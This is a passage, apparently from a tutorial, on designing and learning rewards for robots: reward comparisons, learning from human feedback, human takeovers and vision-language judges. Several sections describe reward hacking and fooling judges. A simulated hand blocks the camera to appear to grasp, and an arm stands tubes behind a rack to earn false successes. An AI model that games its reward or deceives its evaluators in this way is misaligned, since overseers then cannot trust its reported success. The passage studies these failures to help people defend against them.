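Sampling situations at random also causes trouble, because a sampled step might move the robot from the laboratory door to a point 50 m away in one second. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a reward model never trained on such jumps gives inaccurate values for them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of having only a few sampled steps.

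For most designers, the biggest obstacle is that EPIC needs a second reward to compare with. If the hospital already had the correct reward, it would use that. Without the correct reward, designers can use EPIC only to check whether several candidate rewards agree, and the candidates may all omit the same thing.

#### Agreement with people's rankings

People who can't write a reward can often rank a few runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such a ranking as the reference. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes every pair of runs and counts the pairs on which the person and the reward agree (P), those on which they disagree (Q), those tied only in the reward (X) and those tied only in the person's ranking (Y):

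coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. A hospital manager might rank four runs like this:

| Run | Manager's rank | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, through an empty corridor | 1 | 9.40 |
| Slow, past a patient | 2 | 8.80 |
| Fast, past a patient who presses herself against the wall | 3 | 9.40 |
| No delivery | 4 | −6.00 |

Of the six pairs, four agree, one is reversed and one is tied in the reward, so the coefficient is 3 / √(6 × 5), or 0.55.

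The team tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning, using the grid with food and water from Booth and colleagues' study. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose the better of two rewards. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient. However, the supposed expert ranking was calculated from the task metric, so it had none of the gaps and inconsistencies of a real manager's ranking. Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the coefficient helped people tune rewards manually, but participants still went through 40 versions of their designs.

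The coefficient counts every pair equally, which can hide a serious fault. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a driving reward scores 0.67 because only one pair in six is reversed, but in that pair it ranks a 10% chance of crashing above staying parked. The coefficient also can't detect a fault that doesn't show up in any of the ranked runs. For example, a reward that ignores fright can score 1 if nobody is frightened in any of the runs. The team therefore recommends choosing runs with very different behaviour.

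#### Rankings of imagined runs

Collecting varied runs, including bad ones, is dangerous on a real machine. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this by asking about hypothetical runs. Their method, EARS, begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing the people affected and the other a facilitator. The conversation produces a short list of measurable features and a plausible range for each. EARS then makes up pairs of runs that differ in at most two features, such as a trip of 60 seconds with one close pass and a trip of 100 seconds with none. A person or a language model picks the better run in each pair, and EARS fits weights to the answers. It chooses each new pair where the answers so far leave the most doubt.

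The team tested EARS on Pan and colleagues' pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, each with two different true rewards, and scored the results with Muslimani and colleagues' coefficient. On one insulin objective, a language model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description scored 0.27, while EARS scored 0.85 when a language model answered the comparisons from the same description. On a traffic objective that balanced speed against safe distances, writing the reward directly again scored 0.27, but EARS scored about zero.

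No human has answered the comparisons yet. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is an open question whether people could judge imagined runs sensibly, since some of the runs are physically impossible. EARS also can't give weight to an outcome that the language models left off their list.

Every comparison of this kind has the same limit: close agreement with an objective doesn't show that the objective is free of loopholes. In the best traffic result, EARS scored 0.95, almost perfect agreement, on the second objective, which was to maximise average speed. Rewarding the same measure had led Pan and colleagues' larger networks to leave a car standing on the slip road.

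## Learning the reward from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

The hospital manager could rank four runs of the delivery robot, but she would struggle to write a formula that produces her ranking. Designers can use such rankings to check a reward they have already written. They can also learn the reward itself from people's judgements, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

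Kaufmann and colleagues argue that this approach suits cyber-physical systems because people can judge a lot of behaviour that they can't put into a formula. A patient can tell whether the robot passed too close, even if she can't say what distance would have been right. People can also teach trade-offs by example. If they choose between enough pairs of runs, their choices show how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid frightening someone, so nobody has to specify the number. The trade-off can also depend on the situation if the reward model works directly from sensor data. For example, a self-driving car could drive more gently when its interior camera detects a child.

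Camera images are hard to learn from, however, because each contains thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend pretraining a network on unlabelled recordings before people answer any questions, for instance by training it to predict the next sensor readings from the current ones and the chosen action. The network may then learn to represent where the other cars and pedestrians are. People's answers then only have to teach it which situations are good, and the same network can be reused for other tasks on the same machine.

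A network that predicts what happens next can also generate runs that never took place. Engineers could ask a person to judge a generated run in which the robot squeezes between a nurse and a bed, without putting a nurse at risk. They could choose rare situations that are missing from the logs, or those where a person's answer would most improve the reward model. But if the network predicts the robot's movements badly, people will judge behaviour that the robot could never produce.

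This position paper has no experiments. It cites earlier work in which pretraining reduced the number of answers needed. For physical machines, it names only a few existing uses of human feedback, in handing objects to people and in manipulating objects.

### Demonstrations: working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with good behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it, reversing the ordinary problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

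That set is usually large. Suppose a porter steers the delivery robot by remote control and always drives at 0.5 m/s. At 1 m/s, the robot would touch someone on 1% of trips. If each second subtracts 0.01 points from the reward, slow driving is best under any contact penalty above 60 points, so the porter's driving fits a penalty of 100 as well as it fits 60,000. The difference matters when conditions change. At night, when fast driving leads to contact on only 0.1% of trips, a robot with a penalty of 100 would speed up, while one with a penalty of 60,000 would keep driving slowly.

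Even a reward of zero for everything fits the porter's driving, because it makes every policy equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as preferring one that clearly separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives.

Many newer methods also allow for mistakes. They assume that people choose better runs more often, but not always:

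probability of a run ∝ exp(β × return)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) describes how consistently the person acts on the reward. With a large β she nearly always picks the best run, and with β = 0 she picks at random.

Like imitation learning, the method depends on good demonstrations. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a porter who is late for his break may rush down the corridor but want the robot to go slowly.

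### Comparisons: which run is better?

A judge doesn't have to be able to drive the robot to say which of two runs she prefers. The usual way to turn her answers into a reward is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives runs A and B the returns G(A) and G(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

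The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. If the returns are equal, it is 0.5. A difference of 2 makes it 0.88, and a difference of 5 makes it more than 0.99. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the judges' answers as closely as possible.

Suppose the manager prefers a slow, undisturbed trip (8.80) to a fast trip with a near miss. The fast trip would score 9.40 with no penalty for the near miss, so her answer suggests that the penalty should be more than 0.6. If she also prefers the fast trip with the near miss to an undisturbed trip of 200 seconds (8.00), the penalty should probably be less than 1.4. Either answer could be a mistake, so more answers would make the estimate more reliable.

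#### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from a team at OpenAI and DeepMind, is the best-known early demonstration of this method with deep neural networks. The team ran three processes at once. The policy practised using the current reward model, people compared pairs of short video clips from that practice, and the reward model learned from their answers.

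| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the benchmark's own reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most, sometimes as good as the game's score |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | The robot flipped, landed upright and repeated it |

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and judges typically took three to five seconds to answer. The experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took less than an hour of judging, while the team spent two hours writing a reward by hand that produced a less elegant flip. This comparison covers a single behaviour, and the judges were the researchers.

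On one task, a simulated four-legged robot learned better from people's judgements than from artificial answers calculated from the benchmark's reward. The team had told the judges to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and that preference guided learning better than the benchmark's own bonus for staying upright. Human judgements can thus provide some reward shaping.

Christiano and colleagues also had to allow for careless answers. Suppose 5 of 100 judges press the wrong key when comparing an undisturbed trip with a collision. The plain formula then fits a difference of only 2.9 points, however bad the collision was. The team therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The expected number of wrong answers is then five, even if the difference is enormous.

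These older experiments all took place in simulators or games, but they showed that a few hundred quick judgements could replace a written reward for simple movements.

### Corrections: what a push means

People who work beside a robot arm can also correct it by hand. A conventional arm gives way when someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path as soon as they let go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats the push as evidence that the robot's objective is wrong.

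In their example, an arm carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet to a table. The person has a reward in mind:

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … − λ‖u‖²

Each φ (phi) is a feature of the movement on a scale from 0 to 1, such as how upright the mug is, and each θ (theta) is the weight the person gives it. The last term penalizes the person's effort, u, because the robot shouldn't rely on being pushed. The robot can measure the features, but the weights are unknown.

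After a push, the robot compares its original path with the corrected one and raises the weights of features that increased. In simplified form:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

Suppose the person pushes the arm down, and closeness to the table rises from 0.3 to 0.7. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2. The robot then stays lower for the rest of the task, and also at a second table where nobody has corrected it.

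But pushing an arm with many joints rarely changes only one feature. If the same push also tilts the mug, so that uprightness falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the formula lowers the weight on uprightness by 0.1, and the robot then gives less priority to not spilling coffee. To avoid this, Losey and colleagues update only the feature the person most likely meant to correct, which here would be closeness to the table.

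In the simulations, a robot that learned from pushes did better than one that only gave way or bent its path in the direction of the push, and almost as well as one that used a much slower calculation of the ideal response. In user studies with a real arm, people taught the robot the task and preferred robots that learned from their corrections.

The method assumes that pushes are intentional, so it may treat a knock from a passing trolley as a correction if the force is similar. An intentional push can also be ambiguous. If a nurse pushes the delivery robot away from a bed, she may want it to keep more distance from beds in general, or she may just need to reach the patient.

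### A written reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward a designer writes as evidence about what she wants. In the paper's example, an engineer tests a robot on grass and dirt paths and writes a reward that favours dirt. She never thinks about lava because there was none in the tests. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive straight through any lava it meets.

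Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

The true return here is the total true reward the robot would collect by following the written reward, and β now describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

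Suppose the hospital's simulator had no wet floors. Possible true rewards that charge 0, 5 or 50 points for crossing one would all agree about every run in the simulator, so the written reward can't tell them apart. By contrast, it makes a true reward that favours long trips very unlikely, since the written reward led to short ones. When the robot meets its first wet floor, it can cross in the usual 60 seconds or take a 90-second detour:

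| Possible cost of crossing | Return if it crosses | Return if it takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.40 | 9.10 |
| 5 | 4.40 | 9.10 |
| 50 | −40.60 | 9.10 |

A literal robot uses only the top row and crosses the floor. A robot that plans for the worst plausible case takes the detour, which lowers its score by 0.3 points if the floor turns out to be harmless.

The same reasoning helps when a reward relies on a proxy. In one test, two sensors always gave the same location for the target during training but gave different locations later, and the written reward used only one of them. The robot that took the reward literally went to the location given by that sensor, while the cautious robot chose a target for which both sensors gave the same location.

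These tests took place in small grid worlds. The exact calculation also requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate it. A robot in a hospital encounters something new almost every day. If it avoids everything unfamiliar, it may spend much of its time on detours.

Two follow-ups start from the same idea. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward can have a different form from the written one, as long as a program can estimate the probabilities. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, such as one for an empty corridor and one for a crowded ward. The robot treats each as separate evidence about a single true reward, so the designer doesn't have to find one formula that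 works everywhere.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

A robot that can identify what it is unsure about can also ask a person about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to demonstrations. If a porter passes beds at distances from 0.3 m to 1.4 m, his driving alone can't show whether he doesn't care about the distance or was concentrating on something else.

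Their method, ASQ, uses the amount of variation as a clue. People who are paying attention to a feature tend to keep it steady, while features they neglect vary widely. The method has four steps:

1. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task.
2. The system measures how much each remaining feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this with simulated demonstrators who did or didn't pay attention to that feature.
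3. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.
4. The system fits a reward to all the demonstrations. It trusts the new ones mainly about the named feature and the old ones about the rest.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Simulated people gave ten initial demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and the robot could then ask for up to five more. The ASQ method generally recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random, and it performed nearly as well as a version that was told which features were missing. The simulated people ignored the neglected features completely, which real people may not do.

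#### The study with people

Twelve people then guided a real arm by hand. Each tried three versions of the request: a plain one, one in which the robot first showed its current behaviour, and one in which it named the feature it was unsure about. Merker and colleagues combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where the full range is 1:

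| Request | Change in the learned reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot shows its behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant but small. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

The improvement also depended on the fourth step. When Merker and colleagues trusted all the demonstrations equally, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, about the same as the other requests produced. When they applied the special weighting to all three versions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So the request may have helped mainly by letting the system assume what people were attending to, and there is only weak evidence that it improved the demonstrations.

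The robot's wording also caused problems. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept as far away as possible, while others showed it a safe working distance and came closer than before. The study didn't test whether the system could find the neglected feature, because the robot always named the right one. It also couldn't show how well the method recognises genuine indifference, because the researchers had told everyone that all four features mattered.

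### Objections and replies

#### People's time is expensive

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. But their clips were very short, and for longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The hospital's judges would need more than 23 hours to watch 700 pairs of complete 60-second trips. A correction or demonstration can carry more information than a comparison, but Casper, Davies and colleagues point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that corrections take more effort and depend on the person's skill.

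One way to need fewer human answers is to choose the questions more carefully. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Pretraining might also reduce the number of answers needed. The hospital could save people even more work by showing them only the few seconds in which the robot passes someone and measuring the trip time with a clock.

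#### People disagree

Casper and colleagues cite three studies of language models in which judges agreed with each other, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. Those judges were rating text, but there is little reason to expect more agreement about robots. In the BIRD experiments, the two raters agreed less about whether a movement looked natural than about whether the robot had done the task.

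The standard formula treats disagreement as noise. Suppose 70% of patients prefer a brisk robot and the other 30%, who are frail, prefer a slow one. The model scores the brisk robot 0.85 points higher, just as it would if all the patients shared the same mild preference for it. Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel, so a frail patient's fear counts no more than another patient's slight impatience.

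Researchers can model groups of judges separately, or let people use a slider to show how strong a preference is. Ratings on a scale contain more information than comparisons, but people use scales inconsistently. A reward model could also take the situation into account, for example by rewarding slower movement near frail patients. But somebody still has to decide whose preferences come first in a corridor that everyone shares.

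#### Judges can't see everything

In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object, and the judges approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

Better pictures can't solve every case. The benchmark's own rewards for the simulated robots penalized large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because judges can't see torque in a video. Removing it is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real arm, large torques use energy and wear out the gears.

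It is probably best to measure force and energy use with sensors and ask people about what the sensors miss, such as whether a patient looked frightened. Judges could also receive measurements with each video, as the video models in BIRD do, but they would need to know what a force of 300 N feels like.

#### A learned reward can be hacked

A reward model is still a proxy, and a policy can learn behaviour that the model scores too highly. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

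Their remedy was to ask for comparisons throughout training, so that judges saw new tricks soon after the policy found them. This helps, but Casper and colleagues describe a remaining problem. If the reward model underrates something useful, such as waiting at a door for a nurse to pass, the policy stops doing it. Judges then no longer see it, so they can't correct the mistake. Imagined runs might solve this, because engineers could show judges a robot that waits even after the real one has stopped.

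A policy may also learn to exploit its judges' errors, as the robot hand did, or to influence their feedback. More answers from the same people won't necessarily reveal this, because the same blind spots would affect both the training and the test. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend several safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way. One such measure for the delivery robot could be a speed limit near people, enforced by a separate controller that training can't change. A loophole in the learned reward might still make the robot rude or slow, but the robot couldn't race past a patient as long as the controller's sensors detected her.

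## Human help while a robot learns on real hardware

When a robot practises on a real workbench, people often have to put the objects back after each attempt. They may also have to prevent accidents and decide which attempts succeeded.

Suppose the hospital's laboratory wants a robot arm to lift blood tubes off the delivery robot and put them in a rack. One attempt in a training session might go like this:

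1. A technician places a tube on the tray, a little to the left or right of where the last one stood.
2. The arm reaches for the tube, following its current policy.
3. If the arm is about to knock over the rack, the technician takes over with a hand controller, steers it clear and lets go.
4. When the tube is in the rack or time runs out, she marks the attempt as a success or a failure.
5. The learner stores the camera images, the movements and the mark, notes which movements were hers, and updates the policy.

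When a person only marks each attempt as a success or failure, the reward is sparse, so an arm that never succeeds can't learn from it. When the person takes over control, the arm gets examples of what to do in the situations where its policy goes wrong.

### Two hours of practice

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that works much like this, except that a success classifier provides the reward. This is a neural network that takes camera images and predicts whether the task is finished.

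An operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which usually takes five minutes. The classifier trained on them is generally right on more than 95% of test examples. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations before practice begins.

The learner keeps the demonstrations and takeovers in one store and everything that happens during practice in another. Each update draws equally from both, so a few minutes of human steering still supply half the training data after an hour of practice.

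The reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for using the gripper in tasks that involve grasping. The discount factor gives the robot an incentive to finish quickly. When the task is inserting a memory card into a computer, the factor is 0.97 per tenth of a second, so a success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23 and one after 8.3 seconds about 0.08.

The team compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning, which for most tasks used a similar amount of human help. This table shows seven of the 12 tasks:

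| Task | Training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 / 13.6 |
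| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | Not reported |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 / 3.8 |

Each policy had 100 test attempts. With 95% confidence, a perfect score on 100 attempts rules out a failure rate above about 3%, so a laboratory that handles 100 tubes a day might still have a few failures a day.

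#### How much the takeovers helped

On three tasks, the team removed parts of the human help:

| Help from people | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Human takeovers were essential for the dashboard task, where two arms have to line up several pins, but weren't needed for flipping, a fast movement that would be hard to correct halfway through.

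Luo and colleagues recommend that people help often at first, then make short corrections with time in between for the robot arm to explore. They warn against repeated long takeovers that finish the task. If a technician always takes the controls halfway through and inserts a tube herself, the learner will overestimate the value of the halfway point, because attempts that reach it keep succeeding.

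Takeovers became rarer during training and eventually stopped, but an operator still had to supervise. For the memory card, the system recorded 32,000 steps at ten steps a second, or 53 minutes of movement in a 90-minute session. The rest included resets, pauses and computing. Training also starts from scratch for every new task, and the 12 tasks took almost 24 hours in total. The starting conditions had limited variation, and the team didn't test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

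*Q-OIL* (2026) reuses this set-up but removes gripper rotation to make the arm easier for people to steer. The robot can only learn movements that its operator can control, so this could be a problem for the laboratory if a tube arrives lying on its side.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used similar kinds of help for longer jobs. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They had already trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. It then practised one job at a time, in rounds of several hundred attempts. People marked the attempts, and an expert took over in some of them to correct mistakes.

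The reward subtracts 1 for every step and a large amount for a failed attempt. A second network, similar to a critic, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 more steps before a movement that takes ten steps, and 70 afterwards. The movement's advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected, is

advantage = −10 − 70 + 100 = 20

If the second prediction were 95, the advantage would be −5. The system labels each movement "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and the policy trains on both kinds. When the robot is operating, the policy's input includes the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of movement that went well.

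Movements an expert makes while taking over from the robot always count as positive. This assumes experts correct the robot well, but Amin and colleagues admit that even experts are inconsistent and that taking over disrupts the robot's work. They rely on takeovers to fix large mistakes and help the robot explore, and on the robot's own practice to improve details such as speed.

| Job | Attempts per round | Attempts with takeovers | Result after two rounds |
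|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 | None | 50% more successes per hour; over 90% succeed |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 | None | 97% succeed |
| Assemble and label boxes | 960 | 360 | Twice as many successes per hour; about 90% succeed at folding and at labelling |

Successes per hour more than doubled and failures fell by about half when the robot made espresso and folded more varied laundry. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

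The folding results show that marks alone can improve a robot that already does a job fairly well. Luo and colleagues' arms did not start with that level of skill, which may be why they depended more on takeovers.

But each box had a time limit of 600 seconds, so collecting marks for a round of 960 attempts could take up to 160 hours of robot time. Amin and colleagues write that the system still relies on people for marks, takeovers and resets. The results also come from a company testing its own product.

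Later work questions whether takeovers should count as good examples. *ROVE* (2026) reports that humanoids are so hard to steer that takeovers are often hesitant or wrong. It uses a learned value function to extract a better policy from this mixed data. *BEE* (2026) trains a separate model on the corrections and measures how consistent people are in each direction of movement. For example, technicians might all lower a tube at the same speed but approach the rack from different sides. Their corrections would then be a better guide to speed than to direction.

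Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, can transfer some skills between robot bodies, according to a blog post by Claru. This is a separate problem from learning through corrections.

### One judge for many tasks

Luo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task, so a hospital with 50 tasks would need 50 classifiers. A single vision-language model could replace them all if it could watch a video, read the instruction and score the result. That score would be used directly as the reward, unlike in the earlier examples, where such models were critics that helped to rewrite reward code.

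Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built a dataset for training and testing such judges. Their scale runs from 1 to 5:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed |
| 5 | Everything done |

#### Making failures out of successes

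A judge has to learn what failure looks like, but most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures from recordings in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations, in two ways. The first was to change the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove". The second was to keep the instruction and cut the video short. They took natural failures from RoboArena, where people had scored robots on a wide range of tasks.

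OpenAI's GPT-5 mini analysed the videos, planned the false instructions and checked the results, and another language model wrote the instructions. The dataset has 54,135 examples. A person checked each of the 2,831 examples in the test set.

The created failures were essential. Without them, the average error of the team's smaller judge rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

#### How accurate the judges were

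The team tested 22 models, including two of its own, which it had made by training the open model Qwen3-VL on the new data. These are the average errors, in points on the five-point scale, for some of them:

| Model | All tests | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
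| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the new training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (lowest ranked) | 1.61 | 1.44 |

GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because it helped create many of the labels and the people who checked them could read its reasoning. On RoboArena, where the original scores came from people, the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

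Accuracy also varied between robots and scenes. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error overall, but was off by an average of 1.39 points on recordings of two robot arms handling towels. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may be more accurate.

#### Progress or success?

Before building the dataset, Lee and colleagues tested in a simulator whether a judge should score progress or only success. They trained a vision-language model to predict each kind of score from video, then trained policies on its predictions for three tasks. Policies trained on predicted progress learned almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's own success signal, while those trained on predicted success did clearly worse. A five-point scale worked about as well as a continuous one, and more accurate judges generally led to better policies.

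The simulator's own signal also recorded only success or failure, so the problem was probably the judge's errors. If a judge mistakes a near miss for a success, a success score goes from 0 to 1, while a progress score may rise only from 4 to 5.

Progress scores can create a different problem, because they also reward unfinished work. Suppose the laboratory's arm scores 4 for holding a tube just above the rack, 5 for inserting it and 1 for dropping it. If it inserts the tube with probability p, letting go has an expected score of

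5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

This is more than 4 only if p is above 0.75. A less skilful arm scores higher by hovering, and while hovering it doesn't practise letting go.

#### What a real arm learned

The team then let a real arm practise two new tasks for 6,000 steps each, with three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
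|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With RoboReward, the arm improved from one success in 20 tries to ten on the monkey task, which is unlikely to be luck. The gap between those ten successes and the 15 achieved with human marks could be luck. The best results came from the simplest reward, in which a person marked only success or failure.

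Some of Gemini's mistakes would have been obvious to a person. It gave 5 points when the drawer was still closed and 2 when the arm had opened it. It also gave 5 points when the arm was holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe the closed-drawer video, it described the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) also reports improving a real robot with a vision-language judge. But *Beyond Pixels* (2026) warns that general models can score inconsistently from one moment to the next, and that models trained on robot data can fail when the same scene looks different. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026) reports that rewording the task can change a judge's reward for the same run. The laboratory should therefore retest its judge after moving a lamp or rewording an instruction.

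### When practice finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge for the tube-handling arm recognises every real success but also marks 5% of failures as successes. If these errors are random and the real success rate is s, the measured success rate is

s + 0.05 × (1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.95s

This rises whenever s rises, so the arm still earns most by really succeeding.

The result is different if all the errors come from one kind of failure. Perhaps the arm sometimes stands a tube behind the rack, where it looks to the camera as if it were in a slot. Out of 100 attempts at each stage of training, the results might be:

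| Stage | Tube in rack | Tube behind rack | Other failures | Measured success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 2 | 38 | 62% | 60% |
| Middle | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Late | 20 | 75 | 5 | 95% | 20% |

At the start, the judge marks two of the 40 failures as successes, which matches the 5% false-positive rate in its test results. But standing a tube behind the rack earns the reward every time, while an ordinary attempt earns it only 60 times out of 98, so training favours the trick. By the late stage, the judge marks 75 of 80 failures as successes, although its response to each kind of failure hasn't changed.

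A technician can catch this by checking some of the attempts that the judge marked as successes. If she checks 20 at random in the middle stage, she will almost certainly find a tube behind the rack. If she does the same at the start, she will find none almost half the time, so one check before training isn't enough. She can then add the misjudged images to the classifier's examples of failure, as Luo and colleagues do, or install a second camera.

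### What people still supply

The three systems divide the work between people and software differently:

| What the robot needs | HIL-SERL | π∗0.6 | RoboReward's arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | Examples of success and failure | An instruction, and people who judge the result | An instruction |
| Marks | A classifier | People | A vision-language model |
| Help with exploration | Demonstrations, and takeovers on most tasks | Demonstrations, and takeovers on some jobs | A policy already trained on demonstrations |
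| Protection from accidents | A low-level safety controller and an operator | An operator on some attempts | Something other than the judge, which scores only finished attempts |

A better automated judge mainly spares people from marking each attempt, which may be a small part of the work. RoboReward's arm made at least 86 attempts per task, based on the limit of 70 steps per attempt. If each mark takes five seconds, the judge saves a person about seven minutes over 86 attempts, but someone may still have to reset the scene and watch the arm.

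The savings could be much larger if the robot also learned to reset the scene, because it could then practise overnight. Amin and colleagues suggest using vision-language-action models to work out how to reset it. But nobody would be there to take over, so safety would depend entirely on the controller and other physical safeguards.

People may also have to step in after training. A company that uses Physical Intelligence's models says on the developer's website that π0.6, the version before π∗0.6, reduced fatigue among its "remote intervention team".

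Luo and colleagues' classifier for the memory card used only camera images, which can't show whether the electrical contacts work. After the arm had assembled the whole motherboard, the team switched on the computer, and it started.

Fast events are also easy to miss. When GPT-5 mini checked RoboReward's labels, it received one video frame per second, far too few to capture blows as short as those in Han and colleagues' pain experiments. A model trained on such labels is unlikely to learn to recognize those blows.

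For the laboratory's arm, a vision-language model could probably judge whether each tube is in the rack. A sensor in the gripper would have to measure how hard it squeezes, and the laboratory would have to test some of the blood to find out whether rough handling had spoilt it.

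## Reinforcement learning in plants and buildings

The laboratory's arm needed a person or a trained model to judge whether a tube was in its rack. Writing a reward function for a cooling plant seems much easier, because meters already record the plant's electricity use, water temperatures and flow rates. A chemical plant also measures the steam it uses and the product it makes. The whole reward function could be one line of code, such as one that returns minus the energy used since the last step.

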